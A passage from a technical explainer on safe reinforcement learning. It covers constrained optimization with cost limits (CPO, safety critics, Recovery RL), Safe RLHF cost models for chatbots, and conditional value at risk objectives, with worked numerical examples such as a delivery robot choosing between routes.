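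The limit holds only on average and only after learning. During the first 99 updates, the robot took the short route on every trip and wrecked at twice the permitted rate. The algorithm also measures J_C by counting wrecks, which is imprecise when wrecks are rare. In 10,000 trips, a robot exactly at the limit has about 5 wrecks, give or take 2, so it is hard to tell from a robot that is 40% over the limit. If an accident is too rare to occur during practice, ν never rises above its starting value.

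### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues tried to enforce the limit throughout learning. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), computes the multiplier from scratch at every update instead of adjusting the old one. It first runs the current policy and estimates its cost. The critics then predict how small changes to the policy would alter reward and cost, and CPO picks the change with the highest predicted reward among those that keep predicted cost within d. If the policy has exceeded the limit by so much that no small change would bring its cost back within d, that update aims only to reduce cost.

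Such predictions are reliable only near the current policy, because a very different policy would visit states that the agent has no data on. CPO therefore allows an average change of at most δ per update, measured by the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ). Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's expected cost is then at most

d + √(2δ) γm / (1 − γ)²

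where m is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from following the new policy instead of the old one for a single step.

This worst-case bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 1,400m. If a step costs at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100 under any policy, so the bound is informative only when m is below about 0.07. Smaller updates reduce the possible excess, but slowly, since halving it requires cutting δ to a quarter. The proof also assumes exact values where the real algorithm uses sample estimates.

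The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Besides the circle task, Achiam and colleagues used one in which the agent collects green apples and avoids red bombs. They trained a simple moving point and the four-legged robot on both tasks, and a simulated humanoid on the circle task. An agent with no limit exceeded the permitted cost, which confirms that the limits mattered. CPO kept approximately to the limit in every environment, and almost exactly in the point agent's tasks.

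With the ordinary multiplier, costs usually ended up within the limit but exceeded it during training. In the four-legged robot's circle task, costs stayed acceptable until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run. The multiplier then couldn't rise fast enough to keep costs within the limit, and they spiked. Starting the multiplier at ν = 1,000 prevented violations in the point agent's tasks, but it could also cut reward substantially. A high starting multiplier doesn't solve the problem in general, because the multiplier falls while the agent is incompetent and may be too low by the time the agent learns a more dangerous skill.

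CPO also uses a signal much like the one in the intrinsic fear method. To leave a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues trained a model to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and added that probability to the cost of each step. They retrained the model at every update. The margin made up for almost all of the algorithm's approximation errors. It also gave the agent a gradual warning, whereas the original cost jumped from 0 to 1 at the edge of the safe zone. Unlike in the intrinsic fear method, the signal tightens a limit and has no fixed weight relative to reward.

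### From total cost to the chance of failure

Total cost suits harms that build up, such as wear or time spent in a forbidden zone, but a catastrophe usually happens once and ends the episode. For this case, three groups in 2020 built methods around a *safety critic*, a cost critic whose cost is 1 at failure and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, it estimates the probability that the agent will fail at some point after taking a given action.

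The critic learns this probability recursively. If g is the critic's own discount factor, then

Q_C(s, a) = g × average of Q_C(s′, a′)

over the possible next states and actions, with Q_C = 1 in a state of failure. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of causing an immediate fall, and otherwise leads to a state where the critic's estimate for the next action is 0.05. With g = 1 the action scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, and with g = 0.7 it scores about 0.10.

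Unlike a fear model, a safety critic doesn't need labels for the states before a crash, because the recursion carries the estimated risk back one step at a time. It also doesn't need balanced batches, which would distort its score. However, its score depends on the policy, since the same action can be safe or dangerous depending on what the agent is likely to do next.

### SQRL: learning danger in a place where falling is cheap

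*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduces SQRL, a method that trains an agent in two phases because an agent can't learn about failure without failing. In the first phase, the agent practices an easier task in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator, and learns both a policy and a safety critic. In the second, it learns the real task while the critic restricts its actions.

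The restriction is a mask over the agent's actions. The policy proposes several actions, the algorithm discards those scoring above a threshold, and the agent takes one of the rest, favoring those with higher probability under the policy. If every proposal scores too high, the agent takes the one with the lowest score. A multiplier also pushes the policy toward low scores, so that it gradually stops proposing actions the mask would remove. Applied to the delivery robot with g = 1 and a threshold of 0.0005, the mask would remove the short route. The robot would earn 8 instead of 8.495 and have no wrecks, because the limit now applies to each action and the robot can't offset a risky trip with a safe one.

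The critic's rating of an action depends on how the agent is expected to behave afterward. If the critic learns from everything the agent has ever done, it rates some careful actions as dangerous because an untrained policy acted erratically after them. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train it mainly on recent behavior under the mask. During practice, they also choose actions that score just below the threshold, since these are the most useful for learning where the boundary lies.

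They tested SQRL on three simulated problems:

- A "drunk spider" has to reach a goal across a narrow bridge between two lava pits, with random noise in its steps, or take a long way around.
- A four-legged robot that has learned to walk at 0.3 meters per second has to reach 0.4 without falling.
- A five-fingered robot hand has to rotate a cube further than in practice without dropping it.

The comparison methods included CPO, three methods that build caution into the agent's value estimates, and soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with no safety critic. All went through the same two phases. With SQRL, the spider fell in 1% of episodes, and SQRL was the only method that was safe during learning. The walking robot fell around 5% of the time while learning with SQRL, and roughly three times as often with SAC. With the cube, SQRL had the fewest drops, but SAC did better at the task.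 The spider also responded to the threshold as intended, going around the pits at 0.05 and crossing between them at 0.2.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy during the second phase keeps its discounted probability of failure below the threshold. The proof assumes a perfect critic, practice data that cover everything the agent will meet later, and a safe action in every safe state. It also assumes that any action that can cause immediate failure does so with a probability above the threshold. Their default threshold is 0.1, so the theorem doesn't cover less likely dangers, such as the 0.001 chance of a wreck on the delivery robot's street.

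Discounting also weakens the threshold. With the default g of 0.7, a certain fall seven steps ahead scores 0.7⁷, or 0.08, and passes the mask. So does an action that commits the robot to a 4.7% chance of falling at every step from then on, although such a robot would almost certainly fall within 100 steps. The algorithm checks again at each step, so it can still catch a distant danger if the agent has a way out when the score rises. Choosing g involves the same tradeoff as choosing the fear radius. Thananjeyan and colleagues, whose critic uses the same recursion, found that a larger g gave earlier warning near obstacles, but too large a value spread the warning over so much of the map that the critic could hardly separate safe states from unsafe ones.

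The threshold is therefore harder to interpret, which weakens the case for using a limit. An owner can understand "a 10% chance of failure", but the meaning of a threshold of 0.1 on a steeply discounted score depends on g. Srinivasan and colleagues tune both the threshold and g during practice. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned both for every task and ended with thresholds between 0.05 and 0.35.

### Conservative Safety Critics: overestimating on purpose

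A mask is only as reliable as the critic it uses. If the critic overestimates the danger of an action, the agent loses some reward. Underestimating the danger is worse, because training then pushes the policy toward an action that looks safe and high-reward. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore bias the critic toward overestimating danger.

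"Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration" adds a term to the safety critic's training that raises the estimated danger of actions the current policy favors and lowers it for actions already in the replay buffer. The two effects roughly cancel for actions the agent has often taken. The increase is larger for actions it has started to favor but seldom tried, so unfamiliar actions look dangerous until the agent gathers evidence that they are safe. The technique comes from conservative Q-learning, which uses the opposite sign to stop an agent from overestimating the reward of actions missing from its data.

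The agent keeps drawing actions from its policy until one scores below a threshold. After 100 failed attempts, it takes the action with the lowest score. The threshold moves with the agent's record:

threshold = (1 − γ)(d − recent failure rate)

where d is now the permitted probability of failure per episode. With γ = 0.99, d = 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If recent failures exceed the limit, the threshold is negative and no action can pass, so the agent falls back on the least dangerous one it can find.

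The main theorem extends the CPO bound. With high probability, the new policy's chance of failure is at most

d + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γm / (1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the error from measuring the recent failure rate on a finite sample, and Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates the danger of changing the policy. The last term is CPO's worst-case excess. In principle, a large enough Δ cancels this excess and brings the total below d.

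With the settings used in the experiments, the critic cannot be as pessimistic as the guarantee requires. Because m is known only to be at most 2, Δ would have to exceed 28 when γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, but the algorithm caps all of the critic's scores at 1. The guarantee would need a much smaller m than anyone can establish in advance, or far smaller policy updates. Under a second theorem, total failures grow no faster than the square root of the amount of training if the limit shrinks over time at the right rate. A hundred times as much training would then raise the bound on failures at most tenfold.

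Bharadhwaj and colleagues ran five simulated tasks: steering a point through a maze with traps, steering a car through one, pushing a block with a robot arm without toppling it, pushing a block without leaving a marked area, and walking on four legs without falling. They compared their method with an unconstrained algorithm, the same algorithm with a fixed penalty of 10 for failure, CPO, and a safety critic that relied on disagreement among 20 networks. Their method cut failure rates during training by up to 50% relative to earlier safe methods, with similar or better task reward. CPO and the 20-network critic also got close to zero failures eventually, so the main gain was reaching that level sooner. Each result averages only four runs.

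Even with the limit set to zero, the agents failed quite often at the start, because an untrained critic gives arbitrary scores and pessimism can't correct them all. The failure rate dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes of 500 steps each. In the car maze, filling the buffer beforehand with 1,000 steps that someone had marked safe or unsafe made early failures much rarer.

### Recovery RL: a second policy for emergencies

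SQRL and the conservative critic use one policy both to pursue reward and to avoid danger. Thananjeyan and colleagues use two policies. The task policy only maximizes reward. When the safety critic rates its proposed action as riskier than a set threshold, a recovery policy takes over. The recovery policy either chooses the action the critic rates as safest or plans several steps ahead with a learned model of the environment.

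When the recovery policy overrides an action, the algorithm records the outcome as if the task policy's proposal had caused it. Suppose a robot arm's task policy proposes to swing left into an obstacle and the recovery policy moves the arm right. The task policy learns that proposing "swing left" moves the arm right, away from its goal, and stops proposing it. Without this relabeling, the agent rarely completed its task, because the task policy did not learn that its dangerous proposals were not being carried out.

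The critic and the recovery policy train on staged accidents before the agent starts. For the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the agent at various points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which an arm must pull a red block out from among others without toppling any, they provided 20,000 steps, of which 363 contained a violation. Performance held up with only 1,000 steps, or about 18 violations at the same rate, but was much worse with no prior training.

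The simulated tasks were three navigation tasks with known positions, a maze seen only through camera images, and the block task with and without a moving obstacle. Most of the rival methods received the same staged accidents and the same critic, so the comparison mainly tests how best to use a critic. These methods included SQRL, a plain multiplier, a multiplier that shrinks on a fixed schedule, and a method that subtracts the critic's score from the reward. Two others, an unconstrained agent and one with a fixed penalty per violation, had no critic. Thananjeyan and colleagues included the fixed penalty because it worked surprisingly well for such a simple method.

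Each method's score was its number of successes plus 1, divided by its number of violations plus 1. In simulation, Recovery RL's score was 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method's. It was 3 times as high on a real surgical robot that had to guide its tip past obstacles using camera images, but that test included only two rivals and three runs per method. This score can favor a cautious agent that succeeds less often. For example, 100 successes with 2 violations give a score of 34, while 400 successes with 20 violations give 19. This explains little of the result, because Recovery RL matched or beat the best rival's number of successes in every simulated task except the one with the moving obstacle.

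The remaining violations had two causes. In the ordinary block task, the recovery policy was already in control during 95% to 98% of them, so the critic had detected the danger but the agent couldn't escape it, perhaps sometimes because the warning came too late. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not active during any of the violations, so the critic had failed to detect the danger. Better recovery maneuvers would therefore help only in the block task. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that an agent with a good critic and a poor recovery policy could call a human supervisor instead. Other researchers train the blocker on a human supervisor's interventions.

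In automated driving, the 2026 systems SAGE and Brain-SAD replace the safety critic with forecasts from learned models of traffic. SAGE still lets an expert take over, much as Recovery RL switches between policies, and Brain-SAD still limits actions to a permitted range, which works like a mask.

### A cost model for language models

The multiplier is also used in training chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that score well. That single score has to cover both helpfulness and harm. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, complying is more helpful but refusing is less harmful, so raters who must pick one response have to decide for themselves how to weigh the two.

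In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked raters to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label each response as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. Raters agreed in 69% of helpfulness judgments and 67% of safety judgments, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference. The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and a separate cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The rankings determine the order of the cost scores, and the labels determine where zero falls, so that harmful responses should score above zero and safe ones below it.

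Dai and colleagues originally aimed to keep the cost of every response at or below zero, but they judged this too difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning and limited the average cost instead. A multiplier balanced cost against reward. It rose when a running average of the cost was too high and fell when the model had become safe enough.

An average is a weaker safeguard here than it was for the delivery robot. The robot's wrecks scored 1 and its safe trips scored 0, so no number of safe trips could cancel a wreck. The cost model gives harmless responses negative scores, which can cancel the positive score of a harmful one. If nine responses score −3 and a tenth scores +10, the average is −1.7, well below a limit of zero, although one response in ten is harmful. Designers can require a lower average, but how much lower depends on the scale of the cost model's scores, which have no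 natural unit.

Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small language model, in three rounds. From the second round on, they also attacked the model with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the training data. On a test set of prompts, the share of responses that human raters labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In head-to-head comparisons by human raters, the final model scored 364 points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness on the Elo scale from chess, which corresponds to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

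These results reflect both the multiplier and three rounds of new data. A separate comparison better isolates the multiplier's effect. Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Models trained with weights of 0.5 or below sacrificed safety for helpfulness, and those with weights of 5 or above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adjustable multiplier, according to GPT-4's judgments.

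The limit applies to harm as predicted by the cost model, which gave the correct safety label for 96% of test responses in the first round and about 85% in the next two. The final rate of 2.45% means about one harmful response in 41. That is a large improvement for a chatbot that might insult someone, but it is far from "never or almost never", the standard for a catastrophe. Training puts little pressure on the model to go much further, because the multiplier falls once the average predicted harm is acceptable. Dai and colleagues describe this as an advantage. They say the model was already safe enough in the third round, so training held harmlessness steady instead of increasing it.

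Researchers still use the same formulation. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that handle images as well as text. It also estimates cost with a running average, but updates the logarithm of ν, which keeps ν above zero. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a new optimization algorithm on the same problem, limiting expected harmfulness with a cost model that Dai and colleagues released. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the tradeoff between reward and cost while the language model generates its response, without changing the model's weights.

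Other methods change the limit or how they enforce it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, which addresses the error from measuring harm on a finite sample. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, so that many harmless responses are less able to offset a few very harmful ones. Limiting the worst part of the distribution serves the same aim more directly.

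## Optimizing the worst outcomes: conditional value at risk

Designers can also keep the reward but change how the agent averages it, so that bad outcomes count more than good ones. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 0.01, an agent that maximizes CVaR tries to improve the worst 1% of its runs and gains nothing from improving the rest. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. The measure comes from finance, and international banking rules use it to measure how much a bank could lose.

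In an ordinary average, good outcomes can offset bad ones, which doesn't help a patient who has only one operation. CVaR prevents this by averaging only the worst outcomes. In the earlier chatbot example, where nine harmless responses offset a harmful one, the average over the worst tenth of responses is +10, well above the limit of zero.

### The definition and two formulas

To find the CVaR of a policy, sort its outcomes from worst to best, keep the worst fraction α and average them. On the delivery robot's short route, 0.1% of trips end in a wreck worth −1,000 and every other trip earns 10. Wrecks therefore make up a tenth of the worst 1% of trips, and the average is

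0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 10 = −91

The long route earns 8 every time, so it scores 8 at any α. The short route scores 10 − 1.01/α as long as α is at least 0.001:

| α | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.99 | 8 |
| 0.505 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 8 |
| 0.01 | −91 | 8 |
| 0.001 | −1,000 | 8 |

The robot takes the long route at every α below 0.505, so even mild risk aversion is enough here.

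The return at the edge of the worst fraction is the *value at risk* (VaR). At α = 0.01 the short route's VaR is 10, because fewer than 1% of trips end in a wreck. VaR would be a poor objective for the robot, because an agent that maximized it would take the short route no matter how bad a wreck was.

Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula for CVaR in 2000 that doesn't require sorting:

CVaR(Z) = max over η of { η − E[(η − Z)₊] / α }

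Z is the return, and η here is a trial threshold, not a learning rate. The term (η − Z)₊ is the amount by which the return falls short of η, or zero if it doesn't. For the short route at α = 0.01, a threshold of 0 gives −100, a threshold of 10 gives −91 and a threshold of 20 gives −1,081. No threshold gives a higher result than −91, and the threshold that produces it, 10, is the VaR.

The *dual* formula gives the same number by changing the probabilities. A hypothetical adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. CVaR is the lowest average the adversary can produce. At α = 0.01, the adversary raises the chance of a wreck from 0.001 to 0.1, and the average is again −91. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, describe 1/α as a budget for distorting the probabilities.

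Under a limit on the average number of wrecks, the robot's best policy was to toss a coin before each trip to choose its route. Tossing a coin doesn't help when the objective is CVaR, because no mixture of two policies scores higher than the better of the two. Mixing the two routes equally scores −42.4 at α = 0.01.

### What the designers still have to choose

Designers who use CVaR still have to know how rare a disaster is. If the chance of a wreck were one in a million, the short route would score 9.9 at α = 0.01 and the robot would take it. The robot avoids the short route only when α is less than 505 times the chance of a wreck. In a problem this simple, CVaR has the same effect as multiplying the loss from a wreck by 1/α. In larger problems, CVaR has the advantage that designers don't have to list in advance which losses to multiply.

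CVaR also ranks outcomes by their return, so it accounts for a catastrophe only to the extent that the reward function penalizes it. If the designers had assigned −5 to a wreck, the short route would score 8.5 at α = 0.01 and be chosen. Knox and colleagues criticized driving rewards that score a crash above staying parked. An agent that maximized CVaR under those rewards would still treat staying parked as the worse outcome.

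Designers must also decide how much activity counts as one outcome. If one outcome is a run of 1,000 trips, the worst 1% of runs on the short route contain about 4.4 wrecks each and earn about 5,500, against 8,000 for the long route. If one outcome is a fleet's yearly total over a million trips, luck largely averages out, and even the worst 1% of years on the short route earn about 8.9 million, against 8 million for the long route. With α unchanged, the whole fleet would therefore take the dangerous street that the single robot avoided.

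Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this effect by applying CVaR to the cost of a single step, drawn from the system's long-run operation. If one trip is one step, the short route scores −91 however many trips the fleet makes. But this measure does not account for timing, so a hundred wrecks on one day count the same as a hundred spread over a year. Their algorithm learns the threshold, the Q-values and the policy together from one continuous run. They prove convergence only to a local optimum, and only if the policy comes close enough to it late enough in training.

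### Learning from the worst episodes

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula turns CVaR into something an agent can learn from. For a fixed η, each episode receives the score

η − (η − Z)₊ / α

Every episode that returns more than η gets a score of η, and each point of shortfall below η lowers the score by 1/α points. This resembles a concave utility, under which losses weigh more than equal gains. The algorithm adjusts η during training, raising it when the fraction of recent episodes that return less than η is below α and lowering it when that fraction is above α.

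Tamar and colleagues (2015) instead used the worst episodes directly. Their policy gradient method runs a batch of episodes, keeps the worst fraction α and uses the highest return among them as a threshold. It then makes the actions in the kept episodes less likely, in proportion to how far each episode's return fell below the threshold. Suppose the delivery robot makes 10,000 trips on the short route with α = 0.01. The method keeps 100 trips, of which about 10 are wrecks. The other 90 each earned 10, which equals the threshold, so the method learns only from the wrecks. A batch of 100 trips would usually contain no wrecks. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) note in *BCPPO* that the noise in such updates can grow in proportion to 1/α.

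A *distributional critic* uses more of the data. It predicts the whole range of returns or costs that may follow an action, not just the average. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) train one to predict future cost. The network takes a state, an action and a number τ between 0 and 1, and predicts the cost that the agent will stay below with probability τ. For τ = 0.9, training penalizes a small underestimate nine times as much as an equally small overestimate, so the prediction settles where about 10% of outcomes exceed it. Like an ordinary critic, the network learns from every step.

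To estimate the CVaR of the cost, the algorithm averages the network's predictions for values of τ drawn from the top fraction α. Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in this estimate is at most the typical error of the predictions divided by √α. At α = 0.01, the error in the CVaR estimate could therefore be up to ten times the typical prediction error.

### Static and nested CVaR

The CVaR described so far is *static*: it applies once, to the total return of an episode. This makes it hard to use with methods such as Q-learning, which work one step at a time. These methods can calculate an average return in steps because the average return from a state is the average over the next states' averages. CVaR lacks this property, and an agent that recalculates it during an episode can switch away from the plan it chose at the start.

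A small game from *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this, though the paper uses it to examine a different problem with CVaR. A fair coin sends the agent to state A or state B. In state B the agent receives 10. In state A it can pass and receive 0, or take a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6.

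Let α be 0.7. Before the toss, planning to pass in A scores 2.9, and planning to gamble scores −7.1, because the worst 70% of runs would include every loss of 50 and none of the wins. The agent therefore plans to pass. Once it is in A, it recalculates. The worst 70% of outcomes from there include some of the wins, so gambling now scores 14.3 and passing scores 0, and the agent gambles.

In *Ergodic Risk Measures*, Rojas and Lee (2025) call a risk measure *time-consistent* if new information can't reverse the agent's ranking of which outcome is riskier. *Nested* CVaR is time-consistent because it applies CVaR at every step, working backward from the last. It also allows step-by-step learning, but Rojas and Lee say the resulting number is hard to interpret.

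In the game, maximizing nested CVaR at α = 0.7 leads to taking the gamble, which it scores at 11.2, although the worst 70% of runs under that plan average −7.1. On the delivery robot's short route, nested CVaR is too pessimistic. Applied at every trip with α = 0.01, it scores 1,000 trips at −91,000, as if 100 of them had ended in a wreck. The expected number of wrecks is 1, and even the worst 1% of runs average only 4.4. A designer who picks α = 0.01 for a nested measure is therefore not optimizing the average of the worst 1% of runs, and may get an agent that is far more cautious or less cautious than intended.

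Rojas and Lee reject both static and nested risk measures for an agent that never stops learning. A static measure with an end date ignores everything that happens afterwards, and one without an end date would require unlimited memory. A nested measure doesn't let later evidence change the agent's view of which outcome is riskier.

### A shortcut that fails

In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed a way to optimize static CVaR step by step. Many later papers built on it, including one on planning the movements of automated vehicles. The method lets the adversary from the dual formula use its budget gradually. If the adversary multiplies the chance of reaching a state by some factor, the *risk level* in that state becomes α times that factor. For example, at α = 0.5, doubling the chance of reaching A raises the risk level there to 1, so the adversary can't distort the odds of the gamble.

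This calculation is exact for a fixed policy that ignores the risk level. Trying every division of the budget and taking the lowest result gives the policy's static CVaR. Chow and colleagues also used the calculation to choose the policy. Their procedure treats the remaining risk level as part of the state and finds the best action for each combination of original state and risk level. The risk level lies between 0 and 1, so a computer can cover its range with a grid. A single computation also seemed to provide the best policy for every α.

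Hau and colleagues showed that the procedure can give the wrong answer no matter how fine the grid is. In the same game with α = 0.5, if the agent always passes, the worst half of its runs averages 0. If it always gambles, the worst half consists of the 20% of runs that lose 50 and another 30% that earn 10, for an overall average of −14. The best possible score is therefore 0.

The procedure gives a different number. Let z be the adversary's chance of sending the agent to A. The coin sets z at 0.5, and with α = 0.5 the adversary can change it to anything between 0 and 1. The table shows the agent's average return for several values of z, after the adversary has used the rest of the budget on the gamble.

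| z | Pass | Gamble | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

A real agent must choose an action before the adversary chooses the row, so it gets the lowest entry in that action's column, which is 0 for passing and −14 for gambling. The procedure instead picks the better action separately in each row, as if the agent could see z before acting. The adversary's best reply is then z = 0.6, and the procedure returns a score of 4.

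No policy can earn 4, because z exists only in the calculation and the agent cannot respond to it. The two actions also tie at z = 0.6, so the procedure could recommend the gamble, whose true score is −14. The method overstates how well the agent will do in its worst runs, which is a bad kind of error for an agent meant to avoid disasters.

Godbout and Durand studied a version of the game with three actions in state A. At α = 0.5, the procedure reports the wrong score and also picks an action that isn't the best one. They then showed that even a better algorithm couldn't find a single policy that is optimal for every α. The best policies for starting α values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach A with a remaining risk level of 0.5, but each takes a different action there. A policy that depends only on the state and the remaining risk level can take only one of those actions, so it can't be optimal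 for all three starting values. Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each intended level of risk aversion.

One sound step-by-step method fixes η in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula and adds the reward earned so far to the state. The final score then depends only on the total reward, so the agent can use ordinary planning methods. The designers repeat the calculation for different values of η. Many researchers have considered this impractical because the running total, unlike a risk level, has no fixed range. Hau and colleagues confirm that their counterexample doesn't affect this method. The counterexample also doesn't affect policy gradients computed from whole episodes.

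Hau and colleagues prove that VaR can be optimized through risk levels, but this is of limited help in avoiding catastrophes because VaR doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond its threshold are.

### Limits on the tail

An agent can also maximize ordinary reward while keeping the CVaR of its cost within a limit. A limit of 25 on the average cost per episode still allows the worst tenth of episodes to average 250. If the same limit applies to the average over the worst tenth, at most a tenth of episodes can cost more than 25.

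However, a tail limit adds nothing for a disaster that either happens or doesn't. If a wreck has a cost of 1 and a safe trip has a cost of 0, the CVaR of the cost at α = 0.01 is 100 times the chance of a wreck, as long as that chance is below 1%. A CVaR limit of 0.05 is then the same as the earlier limit of 0.0005 wrecks per trip. Tail limits are useful when harm varies in severity or builds up over an episode.

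Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic combines such a limit with the distributional critic described above. The multiplier ν now applies to the predicted CVaR of future cost, and the algorithm adjusts ν using the CVaR of the costs in recent episodes. Keswani and colleagues use recorded costs for the adjustment because a critic that underestimates the tail early in training would keep ν too low. An older method, WCSAC, uses the critic's estimate for both the penalty and the adjustment. The policy in the newer method still depends on the critic, which calculates CVaR separately from each state and therefore doesn't measure quite the same tail as the recorded episodes.

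On ten simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25, the algorithm had the lowest average cost in seven, counting one tie, and stayed under the limit in all ten. Because these are average costs, they are only limited evidence about the worst episodes. The algorithm also adds random noise to its reward critics' updates, an unusual step that may account for part of its success. In a more informative test that varied only α, lowering it from 1 to 0.2 reduced average cost with little effect on reward. At α = 1, average cost was often near or above the limit. In a driving simulator with a limit of 0.1 collisions or similar violations per episode, every method stayed above the limit.

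BCPPO also aims at rare, costly events, but it penalizes actions on which its cost critics disagree and, as Hou and colleagues note, does not estimate the probability of a tail event. It trains five critics with different starting weights and different random selections of the data. Hou and colleagues derive the penalty from a formula that Louis Bachelier developed in 1900 for pricing options. The penalty simplifies to a constant, about 0.0145 in their default settings, times the spread of the five critics' predictions.

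If the delivery robot has driven the short route a million times, all five critics should give similar estimates of the route's average cost and the penalty should nearly vanish, although the street is as dangerous as ever. Disagreement shows where the critics lack data, a signal missing from the fear scores of SAGE and Brain-SAD. Hou and colleagues tested this by removing one region of the training data and retraining the critics. Disagreement identified the missing data better than when they removed the same amount at random.

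They also compared BCPPO with six other methods on five simulated tasks, training each method five times per task, for a total of 175 runs. In 18 runs, the final policy's average cost was within the limit but its tail cost exceeded it. Their measure of tail cost is crude because it uses only the worst of 20 test episodes, and they designed the cost signal to spike occasionally. Even so, the result confirms that an agent can satisfy an average limit and still have high-cost episodes.

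No other method beat BCPPO on both average return and tail cost in any task, but some had a better trade-off between the two. On the navigation task Goal1, a policy gradient method that weights the worst episodes had almost the same return as BCPPO (17.1 against 17.4) with less than a third of the tail cost. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, Constrained Policy Optimization had three times BCPPO's return and only a slightly higher tail cost (0.015 against 0.013). The disagreement penalty is multiplied by ν, so it has no effect when ν is zero. In the task with a simulated four-legged robot, ν was above zero in only 0.1% of recorded updates, so the penalty can hardly explain the results there.

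### Training language models on their worst responses

A language model that is usually harmless may still occasionally give a terrible answer. Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) addressed this with risk-averse RLHF. Their method updates the model using its lowest-scoring responses, to raise the average score of the worst fraction α.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, reran this method on Pythia-70M, a very small model with 70 million parameters. In one task, the score was the negative of a harmfulness rating, so higher was better. Over the worst fifth of responses, the untrained model scored −2.83, a model trained with α = 0.9 scored 5.57, and a model trained with α = 0.1 scored 8.48. The model trained with α = 0.1 also scored higher over the worst 80%, with 9.14 against 8.74, so training on the tail did not reduce performance over this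 wider range. When the task was to write positive film reviews, the model trained with α = 0.1 did better over the worst fifth but worse over the worst 80%, with 0.79 against 0.89. The latter difference may be noise, since the standard deviations were about 0.25.

A medical adviser and a writing assistant may need different values of α, and risk-averse RLHF requires a new round of training for each value. Liu and colleagues train one model that takes α as an input. They add five small sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers, which control how it relates words to one another, and a second network mixes the five according to α. These additions make the model about 1% larger. Training uses the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, and another network predicts the threshold η for each prompt and each α.

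Liu and colleagues trained the model with α at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested it at values in between. On the harmfulness task it scored 8.54 at α = 0.2 and 9.19 at α = 0.8, while separate models trained for those values scored 8.58 and 9.21. A larger language model used as a judge chose the separate models in 52% to 56% of comparisons on this task. Stating the desired α in an untrained model's prompt produced scores of only 0.98 to 1.63.

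This success doesn't contradict Godbout and Durand's proof that one policy can't work for every α. Their proof concerns policies that receive a remaining risk level, which changes from step to step, whereas Liu and colleagues' model receives the user's chosen α, which stays the same throughout the response.

Both methods calculate CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts. This protects against occasional bad responses to ordinary prompts, but less against a rare prompt that nearly always draws a harmful response, because that prompt has little weight in the average.

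*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by pooling the costs of all responses to all prompts. Its method, RAD, sorts the costs of the new model and a reference model, compares them rank by rank, and requires the new model's costs to be lower by a set total. Designers choose how much each rank counts. Equal weights give the average cost, and weighting only the highest costs gives CVaR. Other weightings rise gradually toward the worst costs. Measures based on such weightings are called *spectral risk measures*.

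The requirement has a gap because it adds up the improvements at ranks where the new model is better and leaves out the ranks where it is worse. Suppose the required total is 10 and all ranks count equally. A model that lowers the harm score of each response in its safest half by 20 meets the requirement even if its worst responses become more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee of lower risk holds in full only if the new model is no worse at any rank that counts. They report that this is typically close to true by the end of training. Weighting the worst ranks more heavily also narrows the gap.

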